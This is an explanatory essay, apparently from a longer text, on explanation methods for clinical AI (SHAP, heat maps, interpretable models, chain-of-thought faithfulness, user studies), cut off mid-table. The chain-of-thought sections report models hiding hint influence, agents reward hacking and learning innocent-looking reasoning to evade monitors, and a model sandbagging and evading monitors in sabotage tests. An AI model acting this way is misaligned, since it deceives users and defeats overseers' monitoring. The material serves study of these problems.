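The credits of 30 and 20 add up to the rise of 50. For any number of features, the credit to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, the fraction is ½ for either choice of S.

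Lundberg and Lee show that only this division meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the model's actual output, and an absent feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its credit must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third condition.

The operator sees a starting score of 10, then +30 for A and +20 for B. These add up to 60, but she still doesn't know whether 60 is correct. The patient's real risk could be 15, or a nurse could have typed in the wrong value for A, and the credits would still be 30 and 20. To judge the score, she would need other information, such as how many patients with a score of 60 went on to fall ill, or a fact about this patient that the model doesn't have.

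The list can also mislead her about the model. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10. The other 20 appear only when A and B occur together, and the rule splits them equally. Without A the score would be 20, but someone who reads "A: +30" may conclude that it would be 30. A credit of zero is also easy to misread. In a simple linear model with independent features, the credit is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. A patient of average age gets zero for age, even if age affects the model's scores more than any other feature.

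Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP represents "knowing only A" by filling in the other features with values from other cases and averaging the model's outputs. Ideally, it would use only values that plausibly go with A, but a common shortcut treats the features as independent, which can pair a child's age with an adult's weight. The proof that there is only one correct division of credit assumes a particular way of filling the gaps, and a different way can change the credits. The number of combinations also doubles with every feature, exceeding a million at 20, so software usually estimates the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression will estimate them if πₓ takes a particular form, so the two methods are closely related.

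### Heat maps

A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the areas of an image with the most influence on the output. The simplest method uses gradients. For each pixel xᵢ, the software calculates ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter, and colours the pixel by the size of the result. The calculation is quick, but unlike LIME it needs access to the network's internals.

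A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may not be what the operator wants to know. Suppose a large bleed has pushed a CT tool's score up to 0.99, where it levels off. Making the bleed slightly darker hardly affects the score, so the gradient there can be close to zero, even though the score would have been low without the bleed. DeepLIFT, one of the methods covered by Lundberg and Lee's framework, instead compares the image with a reference r, such as a blank image. It divides the difference in score among the pixels, so that their contributions add up to f(x) − f(r). The resulting map depends on the choice of reference.

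A heat map on a scan gives the clinician a place to look again, and it is most informative when that place makes no medical sense. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the lungs. Rudin thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. When the highlighted area is medically sensible, the map is much less informative, because it doesn't show how the model used that area. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for why a photo might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a flute.

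Some tools draw a box around a suspected bleed because their developers trained them to locate bleeds. The box is another output, like the score, and can also be wrong, even though it may look like an explanation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The software looks for an input x′ that gets a different decision but is otherwise as close as possible to the real input x:

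minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Choosing the distance d requires judging whether $1,000 less debt is a smaller change in an applicant's life than, say, another year in the same job. The answer may differ from one applicant to the next.

For an operator, the most useful part is often how close the case was to the other decision. Suppose a nurse reads that a sepsis alarm would not have sounded if the patient's heart rate had been four beats per minute lower. She has a reason to take the pulse again, since an ordinary measurement error could have set off the alarm. Slowing the heart with a drug would silence the alarm but leave the infection untreated. The explanation also leaves out whatever didn't need to change, so the alarm may have depended mostly on a blood test that it never mentions.

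### Similar cases and prototypes

Doctors often reason from earlier patients, and software can help by retrieving past cases that the model treats as similar to the new one. For example, it can compare the numbers a network computes internally for each image and pick the cases with the closest values. The clinician might then see five old scans next to the new one and judge whether they look alike.

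If the hospital knows the final diagnoses of those five patients, they give her evidence about her own patient, which a LIME or SHAP list cannot do. If the display also includes the model's earlier outputs and three of the five were wrong, she learns that the model may do badly on this kind of scan. Five cases is a small sample, but few other explanations show an operator so directly where the model fails.

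Prototype networks classify inputs by comparing them with learned examples. In the version Rudin describes, the network learns typical parts of each class during training, such as the head of a blue jay. It then measures how closely parts of a new photo resemble these prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose the class. The user sees a bird's head, throat and feathers next to the prototypes they matched. These comparisons produce the answer, so the explanation isn't post-hoc. However, the user can't tell from a similarity score whether the network matched two throats by colour, shape or texture.

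### Concepts

Concept-based explanations use terms that radiologists might use themselves, such as "swelling" or "irregular edge", rather than pixels. One approach starts with two sets of images, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. The software finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. Then it measures how much the output changes when the internal numbers for an image move slightly in that direction. Repeating this over many images shows how strongly the concept affects a whole class of outputs, which can help someone understand how the model works in general.

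In another design, the model first estimates whether each concept is present and then calculates the output from those estimates alone. A radiologist can see that the model found an irregular edge and, if they disagree, correct that estimate and see how the score changes.

Concept names can give a false sense of understanding. Hildt describes an experimental model that recommends for or against medical interventions in ethically difficult cases. Its 21 nodes stand for facts about the patient and ethical concepts such as autonomy and beneficence, and users can see how much weight each concept had. But the tool doesn't specify what "autonomy" means, and Hildt points out that people from different backgrounds may understand it differently. Similarly, a network's "irregular edge" concept might include features a radiologist would call something else.

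### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Most of these methods try to explain a black box that already exists. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that developers should usually build a model that people can understand instead. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every respect could replace it, so a simpler explanation must differ from it somewhere, and the operator doesn't know where.

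One alternative is a rule list. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm found the list by looking for the f that minimises

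(1/n) Σ 1[f gets training case i wrong] + λ × size(f)

where n is the number of training cases and the size is the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. LIME strikes a similar balance between fit and simplicity, but it fits its formula to a black box's answers near one case. The rule list fits what actually happened to people, and it makes the predictions itself.

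Sparse scores resemble the point systems that doctors have long used. Rudin presents one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds points for prior arrests, plus another if any was for breaking a local ordinance. It also adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for people 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. A total of two points corresponds to a risk of 73.1%.

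An operator can work this out on paper, so she knows how the model works, why it gave this output and what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, according to Rudin, and many judges may not know this. A judge with the scoring sheet would notice the omission at once and could allow for it. Short forms also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. But even with the sheet, the judge doesn't know whether the model's estimate of 73.1% is right for the person in front of her.

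Additive models are more flexible:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve that turns one feature into points, so risk can fall steeply with age and then level off, which a linear formula doesn't allow. The operator reads the points off the curves. But a purely additive model couldn't reproduce the SHAP example. A adds 20 and B adds 10, so together they would bring the score to only 40, and reaching 60 requires an extra term for the pair. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, includes such terms.

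Rudin argues that simple models can predict as well as complicated ones because many datasets allow many different models of about equal accuracy, and a large group of models probably contains a simple one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that this happens when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Complicated models then have little extra pattern to find. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear method. The power company's engineers could also understand the simpler model and point out problems in the data.

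### How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), to which Rudin contributed, claims that black boxes have no performance advantage over interpretable models. Some recent evidence is consistent with this. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models. With one set of inputs, the boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the best of the others scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap below 0.005 wouldn't matter. As the title indicates, inputs that give away the answer affected reported accuracy more than the type of model did. Interpretable models also help people notice this sort of problem.

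Broader comparisons support the claim less. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of prediction methods for tables of data, rates them by Elo, a system that uses only wins and losses. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point gap means an expected win rate of 91%. The best version of the explainable boosting machine was rated 1292, against 1569 for a neural network called RealMLP, and that 277-point gap means RealMLP should win about 83% of their contests. Elo doesn't measure the size of the wins, but *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had an error 14.4% lower, on average, than the explainable boosting machine's. If the interpretable model's error were 10%, the best method's would be about 8.6%.

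Black boxes have kept improving. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabular foundation model, a network that learns from a huge number of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Its developers report a rating of 1,676 on the TabArena benchmark, where it ranks only 11th of 99 methods. Ratings from different dates aren't strictly comparable because they depend on which methods are being compared.

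So the blanket claim is too strong, but a hospital can't work out from an average over dozens of datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own task. In the heart study, the loss was negligible. The evidence better supports one of Rudin's milder proposals, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem.

A fair comparison may require trying more than one interpretable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Newer designs may also narrow the accuracy gap with black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables that is made interpretable with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal numbers down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The network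 beat the other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched the black boxes on two. This is encouraging, but it suggests that older interpretable models were less accurate than they could have been.

For images and language, critics of Rudin's proposal have a much stronger case. Rudin accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photo of a chair always shows a chair. That explanation only partly fits medical images. A bleed is either there or not, but experts can disagree about a faint one, and predicting what will happen to the patient is noisier still. Rudin's earlier paper reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers had derived them from, but its example is identifying birds, so a CT tool would need its own test. There is no comparable substitute for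 language tasks such as drafting a discharge letter.

Interpretable models can also be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in explainable boosting machines often have such irregular contours that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's simpler alternative was about as accurate as standard additive models on six benchmarks and came close to those with pair terms. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) points out that more than one set of curves can produce the same predictions, so an operator may read a meaning into one curve that the data don't establish.

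If no equally good interpretable model exists, an approximate explanation may be better than none. Hatherley and colleagues point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They also recommend combining explanations with information about a system's reliability, training data and known difficult cases. A clinician could use that information to work out where the model is likely to be wrong, which a LIME or SHAP list rarely shows. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations improve decisions.

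Other researchers study a network's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it produces as it processes an input. They can link some of these patterns to recognisable features and sometimes change the output by altering them. So far, this work is mainly useful to developers. Cheng and colleagues chose which parts of their model to redesign partly because an earlier study had found that many layers in such models contribute little and that the models rely on simple comparisons of similarity. An operator could take from this a rough idea of how the model works, and perhaps some caution about patients unlike those in its data, but she couldn't use it during a shift to judge whether the score on her screen is right. Before an internal pattern could serve as a warning for her, someone would have to test whether it appears more often when the model is wrong.

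## Do explanations report what the model actually did?

A clinician who sees a heat map over a CT scan will probably take it as a record of what the model relied on, but she can't confirm this by looking at the map. Sun (2026) distinguishes three properties of an explanation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*: plausibility, faithfulness and utility. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable the explanation seems to people, and utility is whether it helps someone reach a goal such as a better decision. The clinician can judge the map's plausibility at a glance, but she needs an experiment to test its faithfulness, which is whether it shows what the model relied on. Sun warns that an unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence in an output or mislead them about why the model produced it.

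Researchers usually can't compare an explanation with a black-box model's real reasons, because nobody knows what those are. One indirect test is to delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes. But a scan with a grey patch over the bleed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Another test, Remove and Retrain, retrains the model without those features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one the hospital uses. A less demanding test is to change the model drastically and see whether the explanation changes too.

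### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image network and replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They started with the layers nearest the output, worked back towards the input, and made a new heat map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned about birds, so a map that showed why it had labelled a photo as a bird should have changed beyond recognition.

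The plain gradient map changed when the weights were randomised, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarser map based on the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map whatever happened to the weights. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original almost at once, a change that someone looking only at the outline would hardly notice.

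In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the random labels and could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

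The maps that failed look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and involves no learning. This resemblance may be why they are convincing. On a CT scan, an edge detector could trace the border of a bleed whether or not the model's score depended on the bleed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, showing that its results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps. The researchers made images with several objects and trained different networks to classify different ones. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful. Passing doesn't establish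 much either, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do. A hospital that wants to know whether its CT tool's heat maps reflect what the model does should ask the vendor for tests of that tool on head scans.

### One output, several explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same output, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

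The researchers then measured how often this happens, using LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. One of their measures is the overlap between two lists of top features:

feature agreement = (number of features that appear in both top-k lists) / k

This measure gave fairly high values for a neural network trained on criminal-justice data with seven features. But k was five, and any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the agreement could not fall below 60%. The methods' rankings of all seven features looked less consistent. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. With news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time.

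The highest and lowest correlations between explanation methods both came from images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they worked on the same patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. SmoothGrad averages the maps of slightly noisy copies of an image.

A gradient and SHAP may disagree and both be right, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to this patient's record, while SHAP is based on a comparison with other cases. An operator who sees a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell which of these it shows. Agreement between methods is only mildly reassuring, because closely related methods such as LIME and SHAP can make the same mistake.

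Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and industry practitioners, most of whom had experience with explanation tools, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. An operator typically sees one explanation, from whichever method the vendor chose, and never finds out that another method would have ranked different features highest.

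### An impossibility theorem

SHAP is popular partly because its credits obey precise mathematical rules. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of these rules make the credits unreliable for some questions people commonly use them to answer.

Suppose a sepsis model uses only the patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infections. The patient's lactate is 4 and her score is 60. SHAP compares her with reference patients, and here there are just two, with lactate values of 1 and 8. Two different models could give these scores:

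| Lactate | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference patient) | 10 | 70 |
| 4 (this patient) | 60 | 60 |
| 8 (reference patient) | 70 | 10 |
| Average of the reference scores | 40 | 40 |
| Credit to lactate | 60 − 40 = +20 | 60 − 40 = +20 |

Model A's score rises with lactate and model B's falls, but the credit for lactate is +20 in both. A clinician who reads "lactate: +20" will probably conclude that a higher value would have raised the score, which is false for model B.

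The first rule, completeness, here requires the credits to add up to the gap between the patient's score and the average reference score. With one feature, completeness alone determines the credit. The second rule, linearity, says that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature must get the credit it would get if its curve were the whole model. Linearity extends the example to models that also receive age and heart rate but ignore them. Age and heart rate have flat curves, so they get zero credit, and lactate still gets +20.

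The general proof works the same way. For any credit and any behaviour of the model near the patient's own value, such as rising or falling, we can bend the model's curve further away from the patient until the reference average produces that credit. This is possible if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks of moderate size are, and if some reference cases lie outside the patient's neighbourhood. So for any credit, there is a model that rises near the patient's value and another that falls there, and both give that same credit.

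Now suppose someone has a rule for reading credits, and on seeing this one she concludes "falling" with probability p. She is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p. Call her worst-case success on falling models her sensitivity and her worst-case success on rising models her specificity. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ p + (1 − p) = 1

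Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1. In signal detection terms, her d' on the hardest models is at best 0, however cleverly she reads the credits. The same argument applies to judging whether the score depends on a feature at all near the patient's value.

This worst-case result relies on curves designed to mislead, whereas a hospital's model is trained on patient data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. In one family of very simple curves, the sign of the credit disagreed with the curve's direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved features up and down by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether the credits predicted what the network did. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all of these tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on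 tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tabular results are more relevant to operators, because the image tests treated single pixels as features and a radiologist would rarely ask about a single pixel.

SHAP's credits do divide up the gap between this patient's score and the average, as they are supposed to. A defender of SHAP could say that the theorem concerns a use it wasn't designed for, but people do use it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results. The theorem doesn't support that inference in general.

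Plain gradients give a reliable answer about very small changes, and all the usual methods work when the model is linear. For anything else, one can run the model again with altered inputs. Suppose the smallest change in score that matters is ε, the feature may move by up to δ, and the score can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. For a single feature, n runs at random values will then detect that the score depends on it with a probability of at least

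1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. But many of an operator's questions are about one feature. A nurse who wonders whether a sepsis alarm depended on the heart rate would do better to enter a slightly lower rate and see the new score than to study a list of the credit assigned to each feature.

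### Single patients

Even a faithful heat map can mislead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, discuss a heat map of a chest X-ray that a model had classified as pneumonia. The highlighted area contains both possible signs of infection and normal anatomy, and the map doesn't show which of them raised the score. The clinician has to guess, and would naturally assume that the model used whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models rigorously instead and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

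One reply is that testing gives an error rate for a whole population, while the clinician wants to know whether the model is wrong about this patient. An explanation at least gives her something specific to check, which fits Hatherley and colleagues' defence of approximate explanations. But a wrong output can come with a sensible-looking explanation, and then she will see nothing odd in it.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

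Large language models can explain themselves in sentences, so their explanations are unusually easy to read. Many also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that, without further checks, people shouldn't treat these steps as an account of how the model reached its answer.

A model's explanation of its answer is more text from the same network, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the answer. A network processes information along many paths at once, whereas a written explanation presents one step after another. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One of the paths worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, the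 model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It presumably learned that description from text written by people.

The paths can also duplicate each other. In another of their examples, a model writes "144 = 12 × 12" on the way to the square root of 144. When researchers delete that line, the model still answers 12. The line is true and relevant, but the answer didn't depend on it. Lanham and colleagues tested for this dependence by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them or inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. Such edits have the same weakness as greying out part of a scan, since the model may respond to the oddness of the edited text.

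Another approach is to add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

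Those models are now very old. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) included reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing before they answer. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that the answer is C. The models usually gave that answer, often when they would otherwise have chosen another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected its answer.

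The percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the specialised reasoning training. This training seems to help, but two studies of the same model differ by 20 percentage points. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

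Clinicians can easily hint at an answer without meaning to. Suppose a clinician describes a patient's headache to a language model and adds that she suspects migraine, and the model agrees and lists four textbook reasons. If it agreed because of her remark, she hasn't received a second opinion, even though the reply may look exactly like one.

One reasonable objection to hint tests is that a chain of thought can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem. They distinguish incomplete text from text that presents a decision process the model didn't use. The objection is strong for the addition example, where the model may have used ordinary arithmetic alongside its shortcut. It is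 weaker for a trigonometry problem that Barez and colleagues describe, in which the prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model's derivation included the value 0.8, which leads to 4, and an analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

Many developers of medical AI treat the written steps as an explanation anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025, then checked the results for medicine and two other high-stakes fields. Fourteen of the 35 medical papers made claims that depended on the reasoning text reflecting what the model had computed. The sample is small and covers papers rather than products, but a hospital may well see the same claim in a sales brochure.

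### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

OpenAI's latest results suggest that models' explanations do not necessarily become more faithful as the models improve. The results concern a related property called monitorability, which is how well someone who reads the reasoning text can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that this model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

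In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in coded text. It also stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. These findings don't measure how faithfully Astra explains a diagnosis, but they are a reason not to assume that the next model's explanations will be more faithful than the last one's.

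The design of future models may add to the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

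Buyers can't easily look up how faithful a model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. An outside group has evaluated 18 frontier models, which suggests a common comparison is feasible.

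### Why the text is still worth reading

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate results. On those tasks, the text is part of the computation because later steps depend on it. Barez and colleagues, who are critics, accept this argument and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. A long calculation is therefore more likely to be faithful than three sentences attached to a yes-or-no answer. Even then, what the text says may not be what helps. In some experiments, suitably trained models solved more problems when they wrote filler such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra text let them do more computation.

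Reasoning text has also exposed real misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues, in work that Barez and colleagues discuss, found that AI agents' chains of thought revealed when the agents were exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored. When the researchers made a monitor's verdict on this reasoning part of the training reward, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", and Baker's result illustrates both points.

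Barez and colleagues answer the objection that faithfulness is too much to ask of a machine because people also invent reasons for their decisions after the fact. In critical fields, they respond, we can check what people tell us against documents and other direct evidence, a step that users of language models often skip. This suggests that a model's explanation is useful when a reader can check it. Suppose a model calculates a child's drug dose from her weight and shows each step. A pharmacist can redo the arithmetic, and if it's correct and the starting figures are right, it doesn't matter much whether those steps produced the model's answer. Checking can also expose errors, as in one of Barez and colleagues' examples, where a model works out the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A careful reader would notice that change, but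 couldn't detect the effect of a hint that the text leaves out.

### Learning the wrong lesson from an explanation

Suppose a hospital teaches its clinicians to accept the CT tool's flag when the heat map covers a suspicious area and to reject it otherwise. This rule may help if the map shows what the model actually used. But if the map behaves like an edge detector, it will outline a calcium deposit as clearly as a bleed, and will look right whether or not the flag is correct. The clinicians will learn that the map nearly always looks fine, and they will accept more correct and incorrect flags. In signal detection terms, their response criterion (c) will fall and their sensitivity (d') will not change. They will also feel that they understand the tool better, which may make them less inclined to check the scan.

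Before running the course, a hospital could test for this by showing clinicians some maps from a copy of the network with randomised weights. If the clinicians find these as convincing as the real maps, the rule would teach them to judge pictures and tell them little about the model. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to teach people that a detailed, well-organised rationale suggests a correct answer. It would be safer to teach them to check the steps as they would a colleague's argument, and to ask the question again without mentioning the diagnosis they suspect.

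## Do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

Faithfulness tests can show whether a heat map depends on the model, but not whether it helps clinicians catch more of the model's errors. Researchers test that by giving people the same outputs with and without an explanation and comparing their decisions.

### Apartment prices with a visible formula

A model with a simple, visible formula should give people the best chance of spotting an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 1,250 online workers to predict what apartments in New York had sold for. Most had help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and the rest had no model. Some of those with a model could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only a box labelled "model". Everyone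 saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models nearly always gave the same price, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

After practising on ten apartments with feedback, participants priced 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than everyone else at guessing the model's output, so they understood how it worked. But on the ten ordinary apartments among the 12, they didn't follow the model any more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

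The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula weighted bathrooms so heavily that it predicted $1.5 million, almost certainly far too high. People who could see a formula could have traced the error to a single number on the screen, but they corrected it less than people with a black box did. Those with the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average.

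The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model made larger errors on it than people without one, and those who saw a formula did worse than those with a black box.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In a third, about 1,000 people priced all the apartments on their own before they saw the model, and showing them the formula then did no detectable harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, except when participants saw a message that the apartment was unusual.

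Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People may also have stuck to the model's price because they had just worked it out for themselves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the harm still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

The evidence comes from laypeople and only two unusual apartments, and an estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately. Still, it weakens one argument for interpretable models. Rudin expects a judge with a scoring sheet to notice what the model leaves out, but the judge must compare the sheet with the case to notice this, and someone busy reading a formula may not do so.

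### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

People can improve their results just by copying a model that is more accurate than they are, so Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. On three datasets, the AI's help improved decisions, but explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

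Three more recent experiments report enough figures to calculate d', the measure of how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers judge whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise, meaning praise for something specific the student did rather than a plain "good job". GPT-4 gave a verdict on each message and was right for 16 of every 20. In some conditions, participants also saw a written rationale, highlighted phrases or both.

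*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 online participants saw an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants chose whether to use each one or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

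In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars whether the asking price in an advert was reasonable. The advice came from GPT-5.1 and was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the overall advice. Some also saw two separate assessments, one based on the photos and one on the technical details, and some saw written explanations.

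| Task and display | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: verdict only | 83% | 71% | 0.41 |
| Praise: verdict and written rationale | 86% | 77% | 0.35 |
| Claims: verdict and certainty score | 73% | 36% | 0.98 |
| Claims: with reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 |
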